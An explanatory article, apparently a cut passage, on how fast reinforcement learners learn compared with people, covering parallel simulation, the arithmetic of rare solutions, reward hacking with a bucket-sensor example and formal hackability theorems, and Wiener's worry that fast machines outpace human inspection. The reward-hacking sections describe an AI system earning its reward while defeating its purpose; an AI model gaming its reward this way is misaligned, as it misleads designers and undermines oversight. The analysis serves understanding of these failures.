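# How fast machines learn by trial and error compared with people, and why they find solutions nobody anticipated

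## Trial-and-error learning and how its speed is measured

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Unlike in supervised learning, the more familiar method, the system isn't given examples with the right answer attached. Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train programs to play chess and Go, drones to race, and robots to climb stairs.

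Trial-and-error learning appeals most when people can do a task but cannot write down how they do it. Sony's robot arm Ace plays table tennis well enough to beat some professionals. In the Los Angeles Times' *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis* (2026), Peter Dürr, one of the researchers behind Ace, said that nobody could program such a robot by hand and that it had to learn from experience. The amount of experience a machine needs is different from the time it takes to gather it, and treating them as the same causes a good deal of confusion.

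### Six throws at a bucket

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes the standard loop. The system observes its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the system receives a reward, which is a number that training is designed to increase. The system then uses the reward to update its policy, the learned rule that turns observations into actions.

In an invented example, a robot arm tosses a ball at a bucket. A sensor under the bucket measures how much the bucket shakes and reports a reward from 0 to 10. The arm can throw softly, at medium strength or hard. It observes only whether the bucket is near or far, and for now the bucket is far. The policy is a table with a running score for each throw at each distance, and every score starts at 0. The program normally picks the throw with the highest score, then moves the chosen throw's score halfway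 towards the reward.

On the first attempt all the scores are tied, so the program picks at random and makes a soft throw. The ball falls short, the reward is 0, and the table doesn't change. The scores are still tied on the second attempt, and this time the program randomly picks a medium throw. The ball clips the rim, the sensor reads 2, and the score for a medium throw rises from 0 to 1. That is now the highest score in the table, so the program picks a medium throw again on the third and fourth attempts. The ball clips the rim both times, and the score rises to 1.5 and then 1.75. Under this rule the arm would keep clipping the rim forever, because the program always picks the throw with the highest score and a hard throw still has a score of 0.

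Exploration, which means trying actions not yet known to be good, gets the arm out of this rut. Suppose the program ignores the table on one throw in ten and picks at random. The fifth attempt happens to be one of these, and the program picks a hard throw. The ball drops into the bucket, the sensor reads 10, and the score for a hard throw rises to 5. On the sixth attempt, the program follows the table again and throws hard. Most random throws from now on will be worse than the one with the highest score in the table. The program therefore has to explore enough to find the good throw without wasting too many throws after finding it.

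Each toss here is both a step (one action and its result) and an episode (one complete attempt, such as a game or a grasp). Most real tasks have many steps per episode. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross rough ground and stairs. Its policy chooses an action 50 times a second and an episode lasts up to 20 seconds, so one episode can have up to 1,000 steps. A neural network replaces the little table. Its inputs include the robot's speed, the positions of its joints and 108 measurements of the surrounding terrain, and it outputs a target position for each joint. The reward is a weighted sum of nine terms. Some reward moving at the commanded speed, others penalize collisions or straining the motors, and one rewards longer strides, partly because they look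 better.

Long episodes pose a problem that the bucket does not. A bad step may cause a fall only a second later, after dozens more actions. Training therefore has to increase the total reward over time rather than just the next reward, which requires working out which earlier actions raised or lowered that total.

### What "faster" can mean

A claim that a machine learns faster than a person may refer to any of four measures, and a machine can do very well on one and badly on another.

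Sample efficiency measures how little experience, counted in steps or episodes, a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, defines it as 1/S, where S is the number of samples (single steps of experience) an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed task. An algorithm that needs twice as many samples is therefore half as efficient. Fixing the score avoids having to decide whether twice the points in a video game means twice the skill. By this measure, people are usually more efficient than machines, often by a wide margin.

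Wall-clock time is the real time that passes while a system trains, whatever amount of experience it gathers. It can fall while the experience used goes up. DQN, a system of 2015 that learned Atari video games from the screen, trained on 200 million frames per game in 9.5 days, according to Dorner. MuZero, in 2019, got through 20 billion frames in 12 hours, with the help of tens of specialised chips. At 60 frames a second, that is a move from about 39 days of play to more than ten years of it, in roughly a nineteenth of the time. (MuZero also scored far higher, so the pair does not compare sample efficiency at a fixed level. Sample efficiency on these games was improving too: Dorner estimates that it doubled every 10 to 18 months.)

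Which of the two measures matters more depends on where the experience comes from. Dorner expects sample efficiency to remain a bottleneck for physical robots, which are slow, fragile and expensive to run. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Parallel Q-Learning* that elapsed time matters more for robots that practise in a simulator, because a short training run lets researchers try the next idea sooner. They also explain why an algorithm that needs less data may not finish sooner. Algorithms that store old experience and learn from it repeatedly need fewer steps than those that learn only from what the current policy has just done, but they had tended to take longer because it was hard to make them use thousands of simulated robots at once. Li and colleagues achieved both sample efficiency and short training times on six simulated tasks by running data collection and two separate learning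 processes in parallel.

Reaction speed is separate from learning speed, because it describes how quickly a trained system responds, however long the training took. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced their autonomous drone, Swift, against three human champions. Swift took 40 milliseconds to go from sensing to acting, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it left the starting podium an average of 120 milliseconds before the human pilots. The pilots did have faster cameras, which refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

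A trained policy is a file of numbers, so it can be copied from one machine to another. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's observation that the same learned numbers can run on a different physical copy of the hardware. One machine's training can therefore equip a thousand machines in an afternoon, provided that they are similar enough. A person who has mastered a serve can't copy the skill to another player, who has to learn it from the beginning. Machines with different bodies may also need separate training. When Rudin and colleagues moved to robots with other bodies, they trained a new policy for each, though with much the same method.

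### The arithmetic of practice time

The time that a machine spends gathering experience follows from four quantities:

T = N × d / (k × s)

N is the number of attempts, d is how long one attempt lasts in real life, k is the number of copies practising in parallel, and s is how many times faster than real time the simulator runs.

As an invented example, suppose that one attempt at a task takes a minute and that a person gets good at it after 600 attempts, or 10 hours of practice. A machine that is a thousand times less sample-efficient needs 600,000 attempts. On a single real robot, k and s are both 1, so T is 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months without a break. If the machine instead practises in a simulator that runs ten times faster than real time, with 1,000 copies running at once, T is 600,000 minutes divided by 10,000, which is one hour. The machine still needs a thousand times as many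 attempts as the person, but it finishes in a tenth of the time.

More generally, if the attempts last equally long, the machine gathers its experience in less time than the person whenever k × s is larger than the ratio of the machine's attempts to the person's. This is easy to achieve in a simulator but hard with physical robots. A real robot can fall only as fast as gravity allows, so s stays at 1, and k is the number of robots the laboratory has.

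T leaves out the time the computer needs to calculate the updates. If that adds another hour in the example, training takes two hours, still a fifth of the person's ten. The calculation can take up a larger share of the training time than that, and running more copies does not eliminate it. Rudin and colleagues timed the parts of their training and found that, for a fixed amount of experience per update, simulating more robots shortened every part except the learning step, where the updates are calculated.

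The walking-robot experiment is a good check on the formula. It ran 4,096 simulated robots for 24 steps each between updates, and made 1,500 updates. That is about 147 million steps, or 34 days of walking at 50 steps a second, and training took less than 20 minutes. Each robot practised for only 12 minutes of simulated time, so almost all of the gain came from k, the number of robots running at once, rather than from running each robot much faster than real time.

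The four quantities also affect one another. As the number of robots rose to about 4,000, training time fell almost in proportion, but beyond that the savings shrank. With too many robots, the policy got worse. The batch of experience for each update had to stay a reasonable size, so more robots meant fewer consecutive steps from each, and the algorithm learned poorly from less than about half a second of continuous motion. Raising k can therefore increase the N that the machine needs or lower the highest level it reaches.

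Running thousands of copies became practical when the physics simulation moved onto the graphics processor. Older set-ups simulated the physics on ordinary processors and ran the neural network on a graphics processor, so data had to travel back and forth between them. According to *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025), keeping everything on the graphics processor cut training from days or weeks on thousands of processor cores to hours on one chip. Training for some skills now commonly takes minutes. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports such a result for humanoid robots, and *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) builds on training in minutes on consumer hardware.

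In games, a system can also train by playing against copies of itself, which is called self-play. AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind, reached a superhuman level at chess this way within hours.

### Solutions that nobody planned

Suppose the engineer with the bucket now lets the arm choose the angle of its throw. After thousands of attempts, the arm settles on bouncing the ball off the back wall, which is more reliable than a direct toss. The engineer had not thought of that and is delighted. The arm might instead settle on hurling the ball flat at the outside of the bucket, which shakes the sensor just as well as a ball dropping in. It would then score a steady 10 without getting a single ball into the bucket.

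The bounce and the flat throw are both unanticipated solutions, meaning behaviour that scores well and that the designers did not predict, whether or not they welcome it. The flat throw is also a case of reward hacking (or specification gaming), an unanticipated solution that earns the reward while defeating its purpose. This can happen because the sensor reading is a proxy reward, a measurable reward that stands in for what the designers want but does not always match it. The engineer wanted balls in the bucket but rewarded shaking. The training process worked equally well both times, and the update rule does not distinguish the bounce from the flat throw, so only someone who knows what the bucket is for can tell which one defeats the purpose.

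Swift, a real machine, flew tighter lines in sharp turns than the champions did. Kaufmann and colleagues did not design those lines. They hypothesize that Swift found them because its training rewards progress over a long stretch of track, while human pilots plan no more than about one gate ahead. Nature Asia reports that Kinjiro Nakamura, a former Olympic player, had never thought one of Ace's shots possible, and that seeing it made him believe people could play it too. His reaction shows that the shot surprised a player, not that it surprised Ace's designers, and people retelling such stories can easily confuse the two.

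Many unexpected solutions achieve the designers' purpose but in a way the designers don't want. Rudin and colleagues let their robot find its own gait, and it always learned to trot, but it often dragged a leg or held its body oddly high or low. The designers adjusted the weights in the reward until these flaws disappeared.

### Systems that are learning and systems that have stopped

Many robots stop learning once they are put to work. Rudin and colleagues write that "our policy is fixed" on the physical ANYmal. The network turns sensor readings into joint positions but receives no rewards or updates. Such a robot will not discover a new trick through practice, however long it runs. It can still surprise people when it meets a situation its training never covered, because it will output some action anyway. Swift, for instance, was not trained to recover from a crash, and its vision system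 can fail if the light changes the look of the track.

Other systems keep learning after deployment. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, in Communications of the ACM's *Robot, Teach Thyself!*, describes training that begins with imitation, continues with reinforcement learning and can include changes on the robot itself. Engineers can deploy a fixed policy exactly as they tested it, but if the policy keeps learning, their tests cover only an earlier version.

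Most walking and flying robots of this kind depend on sim-to-real transfer, which means training a policy in a simulator and then running it on a physical robot. The simulator never matches reality perfectly. ANYmal's real map of the ground was worse than its simulated one, so Rudin and colleagues capped the commanded speed at 0.6 metres a second. They sent the policy's output straight to the motors without adding a safety layer, a separate mechanism that blocks or replaces an action that would break a fixed limit.

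### Three claims

Three claims about these machines often appear together. The article in Communications of the ACM contains all three within a couple of pages: simulators shorten training, a robot may find "novel strategies no human has considered", and without enough human oversight it could do unforeseen harm.

Whether machines learn faster than people depends on how speed is measured. For wall-clock time, it also depends on whether a good simulator of the task exists.

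Speed does not obviously lead to surprising solutions. In the invented example, making 600,000 attempts is the same search whether it takes an hour or 14 months. If speed matters here, it is probably because it makes so many attempts practical, and perhaps because it leaves people less time to look at what the system is doing.

The remaining claim is that surprises are harder to predict and control in physical machines. In its favour, no simulator matches the world exactly, and a mistake can break things or injure someone. But engineers can cap the speed and force of a robot's motors, and they can test a fixed policy in a great many simulated trials before running it on a real robot.

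## Theoretical arguments for why many trials turn up unforeseen solutions

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of every machine, the arm with the bucket should never have found a bounce that its engineer had not thought of. Between 1950 and 1960, Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel all discussed whether machines can originate anything. Together they gave most of the explanation for unanticipated solutions, but they worked out little of the arithmetic behind it.

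### The dispute over Lovelace's claim

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to the objection that machines can never surprise us by saying that they surprised him "with great frequency". He would guess that the voltage in one place was the same as in another, forget that he had guessed, and then get a result he had not expected. He thought the objection also rested on the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. For example, a person can learn the rules of chess in an afternoon, but nobody yet knows whether those rules allow White to force a win.

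A small program that Turing ran on the Manchester computer is a better example than his wiring mistakes. It used 1,000 units of storage and, given a sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to work out from its replies how it would answer a number they had not tried. The program was this opaque without learning anything, which suggests that it would be hard to predict a trained policy just by watching it.

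Turing also wrote about machines that do learn, and he had tried to teach one with rewards and punishments, though he thought his teaching method too unorthodox to count as a success. He described learning as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, expected a very large number of behaviours to qualify, and recommended building some randomness into the search. This is close to a modern explanation of unanticipated solutions. A reward measures only how good the result is, so if a thousand methods score well, nothing in the reward steers the search toward the one the teacher had in mind.

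Turing also saw why such learning is slow. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, the amount of information the pupil receives is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments given. He compared this to learning a poem by playing Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no".

Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, worried about the opposite case, in which the machine is fast and the people are slow. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in Science, Wiener (1960) accepts that people may be able to understand any machine they build "sooner or later", but they may not do so until long after it has finished its task, when their criticism is useless. An off switch is not much help if they don't know when to press it. Wiener compares the supervisor of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles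 work but who cannot stand up because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener also worried about the goals machines would be given. He expected that engineers would have to train military machines on war games because there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules for winning the game differed from the country's real aims, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing the country's survival. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he had made a similar point a decade earlier, writing in an unpublished 1949 essay for the New York Times that machines would do what people asked for and not what they ought to have asked for.

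Wiener's evidence that machines already escaped their makers' full control came from programs that played checkers. The best known was by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, who reported in July 1959 that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a computer to learn to play better than the person who had programmed it. Samuel disagreed with Wiener and published a refutation in Science in September 1960. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer laid down.

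Samuel's own program is a good test of his claim. He gave it the rules, a list of features of the board that might matter, and what he called a sense of direction, which included the assumption that it is good to have more pieces than the opponent. He pointed out that if he reversed the sign of that term, the program would play "give-away" checkers and get better at giving its pieces away with practice. So Samuel supplied the goal but left the program to find the relative weights of the other features by playing.

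Samuel is right if "put in" means that the output follows from the program, its data and any random numbers it draws. This is a useful point, because it means that when a machine throws balls at the side of a bucket, the explanation is in its reward and not in some hidden will. If "put in" means that the programmer knew what would come out, Turing had already explained why this is false. Wiener could easily have accepted the first meaning, since he was afraid that people would put in the wrong purpose. He and Samuel disagreed about whether anyone would notice the mistake in time.

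Wiener's article is stronger on principle than on evidence here. One of his examples is an automatic bottle factory that maximises production until its owner is bankrupt. The owner loses his money because he finds out six months late that the bottles aren't selling, which could happen even if the factory learned nothing and wasn't especially fast. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He still disagreed with Wiener after Wiener's death. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" because computers had done so much good. That may have been a fair verdict on computers up to 1981, but hardly any of them learned by trial and error, so it doesn't settle the question about machines that do.

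### The chance of meeting a rare solution

Suppose that each attempt has a small chance p of hitting on some unusual solution. The chance that one attempt misses it is 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all N of them miss it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of meeting the solution at least once is everything that is left:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

We can try this on a small puzzle from Turing's article, which is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Turing suggests either counting up from 51 or picking numbers at random. The only answer is 81, which counting up reaches on the 31st try. Each random pick has about a 1 in 150 chance of being right, so the chance of finding the answer is about 63% after 150 picks and 99% after about 690. Random search is inefficient here because there is only one answer. Turing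 preferred it for learning because he thought good behaviours were plentiful, and because a systematic search can spend a long time in a stretch that contains none.

Now let p be one in a million. An engineer who tries the task by hand a hundred times has a 0.01% chance of finding the solution. A million attempts raise the chance to 63%. A machine that makes ten million attempts has a more than 99.99% chance, and will find the solution about ten times on average.

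A task may have many one-in-a-million solutions, which is more worrying than having just one. If there are a thousand, each with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, the hundred attempts by hand will turn up at least one about 10% of the time. The ten million attempts will usually find all thousand. The engineer can therefore be quite confident that something strange will turn up, without having any idea what it will be.

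After the arm finds a solution once, it still has to learn to repeat it, and the reward makes this possible. In an invented example, every success doubles the odds of making the same throw again. If the odds start at one in a million, the first success takes about a million attempts. The odds are then two in a million, so the second success takes about half a million more, the third a quarter of a million, and so on. After twenty successes and about two million attempts, the arm makes the unusual throw about half the time. About half of those attempts came before the first success.

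Many real algorithms average over a large batch of experience before each update, so one lucky attempt among thousands may barely change the policy. Algorithms that store old experience can learn from the same lucky attempt repeatedly. In either case, the policy moves towards that attempt only if it scored better than what the policy already does.

### Where the formula goes wrong

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that p stays the same. Neither is true of reinforcement learning. The 4,096 simulated walking robots in the previous section all ran the same policy, so they differed only in the ground they walked on and the random variation in their actions.

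The chance p also changes as the policy changes. It goes up if ordinary improvement happens to bring the policy closer to the unusual solution, and it goes down as the policy settles into a habit and explores less. With a different chance on each attempt, and still treating the misses as independent, the formula becomes:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If p starts at one in a million and halves after every million attempts, P never exceeds about 86%, however long the training runs. A system can therefore make a billion attempts and still miss a solution that the simple formula gives it a nearly 100% chance of finding.

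Exploration also tends to stay near what the policy already does. A robot that explores by adding a little random noise to its joint positions will try slightly longer or shorter steps, but it won't try a cartwheel. If the noise follows a bell curve, a throw at least five standard deviations harder than the arm's normal throw comes up about once in 3.5 million attempts, so ten million attempts will probably include one. A throw at least ten standard deviations harder comes up about once in 10²³ attempts, which is more than any computer could run.

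Solutions that need several unlikely steps in a row are harder still to find. If a trick takes four steps and the policy has a 1 in 100 chance of making each one, it makes all four once in a hundred million attempts. Ten million attempts then give a 10% chance of seeing the trick, and a fifth step lowers that to 0.1%. But if each step earns some reward of its own, the arm can learn them one at a time. It needs about a hundred attempts to find each step, plus however many it takes to learn to repeat it reliably. Learning the whole trick then takes hundreds or thousands of attempts instead of a hundred million.

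Samuel faced this problem with checkers. He estimated that exploring every path through the game would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of moves and take 10²¹ centuries, even at three choices per billionth of a second. His program looked only a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by adding up terms for intermediate goals, such as having more pieces, which were meant to indicate progress towards a win. But with two kings against one, nearly every move kept the game winnable, so the scores didn't favour the move that led directly to the win. Samuel fixed this by reducing a score slightly for every move of delay. He reports that several early attempts at learning failed because they had nothing like this to steer the program towards a win.

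Even with many attempts, trial and error therefore favours solutions that the policy can reach in small steps, each scoring a little better than the last. Rewards for partial progress make far more solutions reachable, but they also give the designer more terms to get wrong. A checkers program might be rewarded for having more pieces, for example, which usually helps it win but does not guarantee it.

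### Attempts between two inspections

None of this arithmetic includes time, and a machine learns the same things from the same attempts however long they take. Speed matters when a person is supposed to be checking on the machine, because a faster machine makes more attempts between checks.

The formula for practice time in the previous section gives this number with a little rearranging. For k copies running at s times real speed, with attempts that last d in real life, the number of attempts between two inspections a time Δ apart is:

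n = k × s × Δ / d

In the earlier invented example, an attempt lasted a minute. A single real robot makes 60 attempts between hourly inspections, which gives it a 0.006% chance of finding a solution that turns up once in a million attempts. A thousand simulated copies running at ten times real speed make 600,000 attempts in the same hour, which gives them a 45% chance. If the engineer goes home for sixteen hours, their chance rises to over 99.99%. The real robot would need 10,000 hours to make 600,000 attempts, and an engineer who checked every hour would have 10,000 opportunities to notice something odd.

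An engineer who checks on the machine can still miss a rare behaviour. Watching 100 attempts gives a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100, and practically no chance of seeing one that occurs once in a million. Under the doubling rule, the unusual throw stays too rare to notice for almost all of the two million attempts. Once it makes up about 1% of throws, it needs only about 250 more attempts to reach half, which takes a second and a half at 10,000 attempts a minute. Most real algorithms update after whole batches, and many limit the size of each change, so the rise would probably be slower, but a long wait followed by a steep rise is still plausible. This is a version of Wiener's problem in which the off switch works but the engineer has no reason to press it until it is nearly too late.

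It is much less serious in a simulator, where a bad throw breaks nothing and the engineer can stop the program at any point. The engineer could pause training after every 10,000 attempts and spend ten minutes examining the policy. The hour of training in the example would then include 60 pauses and take 11 hours in all, an hour longer than the person needed to learn the task. Alternatively, the engineer can let training run and inspect only the finished policy, but that is reasonable only if the policy stops learning before it goes into a real robot.

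### Predicting the result without predicting the moves

Turing thought that the teacher of a learning machine would know little about what went on inside it but might still predict its behaviour "to some extent". In two 2008 essays, *Belief in Intelligence* and *Expected Creative Surprises*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained which part of the behaviour is predictable. If a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know, he can predict that they will arrive but not which turns the friend will take. Likewise, an amateur watching the chess champion Garry Kasparov play a weak opponent can safely bet on who will win without being able to predict Kasparov's next move.

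This is different from ordinary ignorance. Suppose the amateur assigns a probability to each move Kasparov might make, and a machine then picks moves at random with those probabilities. To the amateur, the machine's moves are exactly as hard to predict as Kasparov's. But the machine plays much worse, because only Kasparov chooses moves for where they lead.

As a player improves, it throws away fewer won games, so the results of its games therefore tend to become easier to predict. But its individual moves tend to become harder to predict, because more of them depend on consequences that the observer hasn't worked out. The usual example is Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. An observer who could predict every move of a stronger player could play just as well by making those moves. Yudkowsky called this unpredictability Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist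 Vernor Vinge, who had remarked on how hard it is to write about characters cleverer than their author. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) considers what this uncertainty means for a system that has to decide whether to trust a more capable successor. The system cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance, so it has to reason more abstractly about the successor's design.

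A skilled player's moves are sometimes easy to predict. In a game as small as tic-tac-toe, Wiener's example of a game with a complete theory, the observer can also work out the best moves, so a perfect player's moves are rarely surprising. Moves become hard to predict when the player can work out more than the observer can, or when many routes are about equally good. Unpredictable moves aren't a sign of skill either, since Turing's number program was highly unpredictable but had no goal.

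The more serious problem is that the observer can be confident only that the machine will earn its reward, which may not be what the programmer wants. In chess the two are the same, because the reward is winning. The arm with the bucket, however, gets its reward from a sensor that detects shaking, whether or not a ball lands in the bucket. A better optimiser is more likely to make the sensor read 10, so if the highest reading comes from hurling a ball at the side of the bucket, a more capable arm is more certain to disappoint the engineer. In Wiener's war game, an observer could be very sure of the points without knowing what would happen to the country. Later experiments have measured the effects of stronger optimisation, but the gap between the proxy and the purpose is enough to show that it can make the wrong result more likely.

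### When a proxy reward can be hacked

Perhaps a careful designer could choose a proxy reward that leaves out some of what they want but is still safe. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) defines this idea precisely, using the term "true reward" for the one that captures what the designer really wants. A proxy is unhackable if no change of policy that raises the expected proxy reward lowers the expected true reward. It is hackable if even one such change lowers the expected true reward.

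The bucket example shows how demanding this is. Suppose the arm can make a soft, medium or hard throw, the sensor scores these throws 0, 2 and 10, and the engineer's own scores would be 0, 5 and 10.

| What the arm does | Proxy reward (sensor) | True reward (engineer) |
|---|---|---|
| Always soft | 0 | 0 |
| Always medium | 2 | 5 |
| Always hard | 10 | 10 |
| Hard 40% of the time, otherwise soft | 4 | 4 |

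The sensor's scores rank the three plain throws in the same order as the engineer's, so this proxy would be unhackable if the arm had to choose one throw and stick to it. But a policy may also mix its actions at random. If the arm moves from "always medium" to the mixture in the last row, the proxy rises from 2 to 4 while the true reward falls from 5 to 4. Changing the sensor's score for a medium throw to 3, 4 or 7 would not help, because some other mixture would cause the same problem. With the other two scores unchanged, only a score of 5 works, and that makes the proxy identical to the true reward.

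Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general situation. The reason is that expected reward is linear. To calculate it, one takes the expected number of times that the policy performs each action in each state (discounting later steps if the task calls for it), multiplies each number by the reward for that action in that state, and adds up the results. Mixing two policies therefore mixes their rewards in a straight line, under the proxy and under the true reward alike. If the two rewards rank any policies differently once mixtures count, there is a change that goes up on one and down on the other. In plain words, if the system may use any policy at all, including random ones, the only proxies that nobody could ever hack are useless or perfect. A useless one gives every policy the same score, and a perfect one ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does. (A true reward that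 doesn't care what the system does is also safe from hacking, for obvious reasons.)

The result is less bleak if the system can choose only from a finite list of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem for this case with a correction. Under a mild condition on the list, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor perfect. In the bucket example, a sensor that gave 0 to both soft and medium throws and 10 to hard ones would be such a proxy, as long as the arm never mixed its throws. But a designer still has to find the proxy without a complete description of the true reward. And a neural network that outputs probabilities can shift them by tiny amounts in almost any direction, so in practice it is probably closer to the case where no such proxy exists.

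The same paper extends the argument from flawed rewards to flawed models of the world, where a policy can look good because the model is wrong. It finds a similar impossibility for these models, and the reassuring result for finite lists does not apply to them.

These theorems show that a harmful change of policy exists, but they don't show that training will make it. In the table, an arm that keeps increasing the sensor reading ends up always throwing hard, which is also what the engineer likes best. Although the proxy is hackable by the strict definition, it would probably do no harm. The harm might also be tiny, or lie somewhere that exploration never reaches.

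Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out. The definition starts with a reference policy, some existing way of behaving, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it gets less true reward than the reference policy. By this standard, the proxy in the table is not hackable if the arm's reference policy is to throw medium and hard about equally often. It becomes hackable if the arm can also throw flat at the side of the bucket and hard throws miss often enough to average 9. The flat throw then scores best on the sensor, with a steady 10, but puts no balls in the bucket.

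The looser definition makes a guarantee possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for a reward repaired by its method does at least as well as the reference policy on the true reward. An engineer with that guarantee would know that the arm's new throw would be no worse than the old one, though not which throw the arm would settle on.

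## Controlled comparisons of people and machines learning the same games

Researchers give people and machines the same unfamiliar game and measure how much each has to play to reach the same level. Machines have needed anywhere from about a third as much play as people to more than ten thousand times as much, depending on the game, the kind of machine and what the learner knew at the start.

### Old Atari games

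Atari video games were a standard test for reinforcement learning in the 2010s, and the best programs eventually outscored people on most of them. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues pointed out in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017) that the programs needed hundreds of hours of play to get that good, whereas people played well within minutes.

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues tested one explanation in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). They built a simple platform game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then redrew it to hide what people would normally recognise. In one version, plain coloured blocks replaced the objects, so players could not tell by sight that a ladder was for climbing. People finished the original game in about two minutes but took more than twenty when enough of these cues were removed. A reinforcement learner performed about as well on several of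 the redrawn versions as on the original, because it had started with no information about what a ladder was for.

Machines have since become much better at learning Atari games from little practice. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), Ye, Liu and colleagues gave their system, EfficientZero, two hours of play on each of 26 games. EfficientZero averaged 194.3% on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human games tester scores 100%.

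Despite that average, EfficientZero scored below the tester on 12 of the 26 games, and its median was 109%. Its score of about 1,400% in Breakout accounts for more than a quarter of the average. It scored about 5% in Frostbite and almost nothing in Private Eye, where rewards are rare.

EfficientZero learns a model of how the game responds and uses it to try out moves before choosing one. These simulated moves take a good deal of computing, but they don't count as experience, so the two hours also exclude them.

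### Seven games with unknown rules

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared people with several kinds of machine. The human data came from 32 people who learned simple video games while in a brain scanner. Each person played six of seven games, with nine levels per game and one minute per level. A level restarted after every win or loss until the minute was up. The objects were coloured squares with abstract symbols, and the players had to discover the rules themselves.

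The rules take some effort to work out. In Bait, the player has to pick up a key and reach a door without touching a hole, and can remove a hole by pushing a box into it. Later levels add cannons that fill holes with dirt, and filling the wrong ones can make the level impossible to win. In Chase, the player catches fleeing birds. A caught bird becomes a carcass, and any other bird that touches the carcass turns into a predator that hunts the player.

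One of the machines was DDQN, a refinement of the DQN system that learned Atari games in 2015. It starts with a random network and learns each game from its rewards. Eight others were reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their reasoning before they answer. They received each position as text, with colours and coordinates, plus general hints about this kind of game. Their networks stayed fixed, so whatever they worked out about a game was in the written record of play, which was part of their input at every move.

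The table gives the median number of steps taken to first win a level by people, DDQN and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the reasoning model whose learning most resembled people's.

| Game | People | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DDQN | DDQN compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zelda | 62 | 54 | 23,940 | 386 times |
| Bait | 75 | 48 | 1,474 | 20 times |
| Chase | 124 | 40 | 1,580 | 13 times |
| Avoid George | 86 | 108 | 471 | 5.5 times |
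| Lemmings | 46 | 70 | 215 | 4.7 times |
| Helper | 71 | 52 | 261 | 3.7 times |
| Plaque Attack | 47 | 85 | no figure | |

Averaged over the games, people took 73 steps, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 65 and DDQN 4,657. Botos and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning models need about as many steps as people, and that conventional reinforcement learners typically need ten to a hundred times more. The gap varies more widely than that across individual games. Zelda accounts for most of DDQN's average, which falls to about 800 steps without it.

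These medians cover only levels that the player won at least once. A person who would have needed two minutes to win a level ran out of time and was left out, while a DDQN win after 20,000 steps was counted, so the medians probably exaggerate the gap in steps. However, DDQN won only 28% of levels, compared with 75% for people, despite having far more practice.

It is harder to tell whether the reasoning models won as many levels as people did. DeepSeek V3.2, the most successful of them, won 65% of levels according to the main text of *Reason to Play* and 87% according to its per-game table. People won about 75% in both. The table may leave out levels that a model never reached, which would make 65% the fairer figure.

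A newer version of EfficientZero averaged 173 steps, close to the human result, but that figure appears to exclude its earlier practice on three simplified levels that the researchers built for each game. When Botos and colleagues included that practice, EfficientZero was about as far from the human pattern as DDQN.

People also needed fewer steps to win a level again after winning it once, typically 32 compared with between 45 and 88 for the reasoning models. Some of the smaller models repeated their first winning route exactly, even when their written reasoning contained a shorter one.

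The reasoning models' internal values predicted the brain activity in the scans much better than DDQN's did, but the correlations were about 0.1 at best. Checks by Botos and colleagues suggest that the match comes from how the models encode the current screen, so it isn't evidence that the models learn as people do.

The earlier distinction between systems that are learning and systems that have stopped is less clear for the reasoning models. A reasoning model's network can be as fixed as ANYmal's, but its play can still improve within a few dozen moves because its input includes the record of play. So to know whether a machine can still learn, engineers have to check what it keeps in memory as well as whether its network changes.

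### Matching 100 seconds of play

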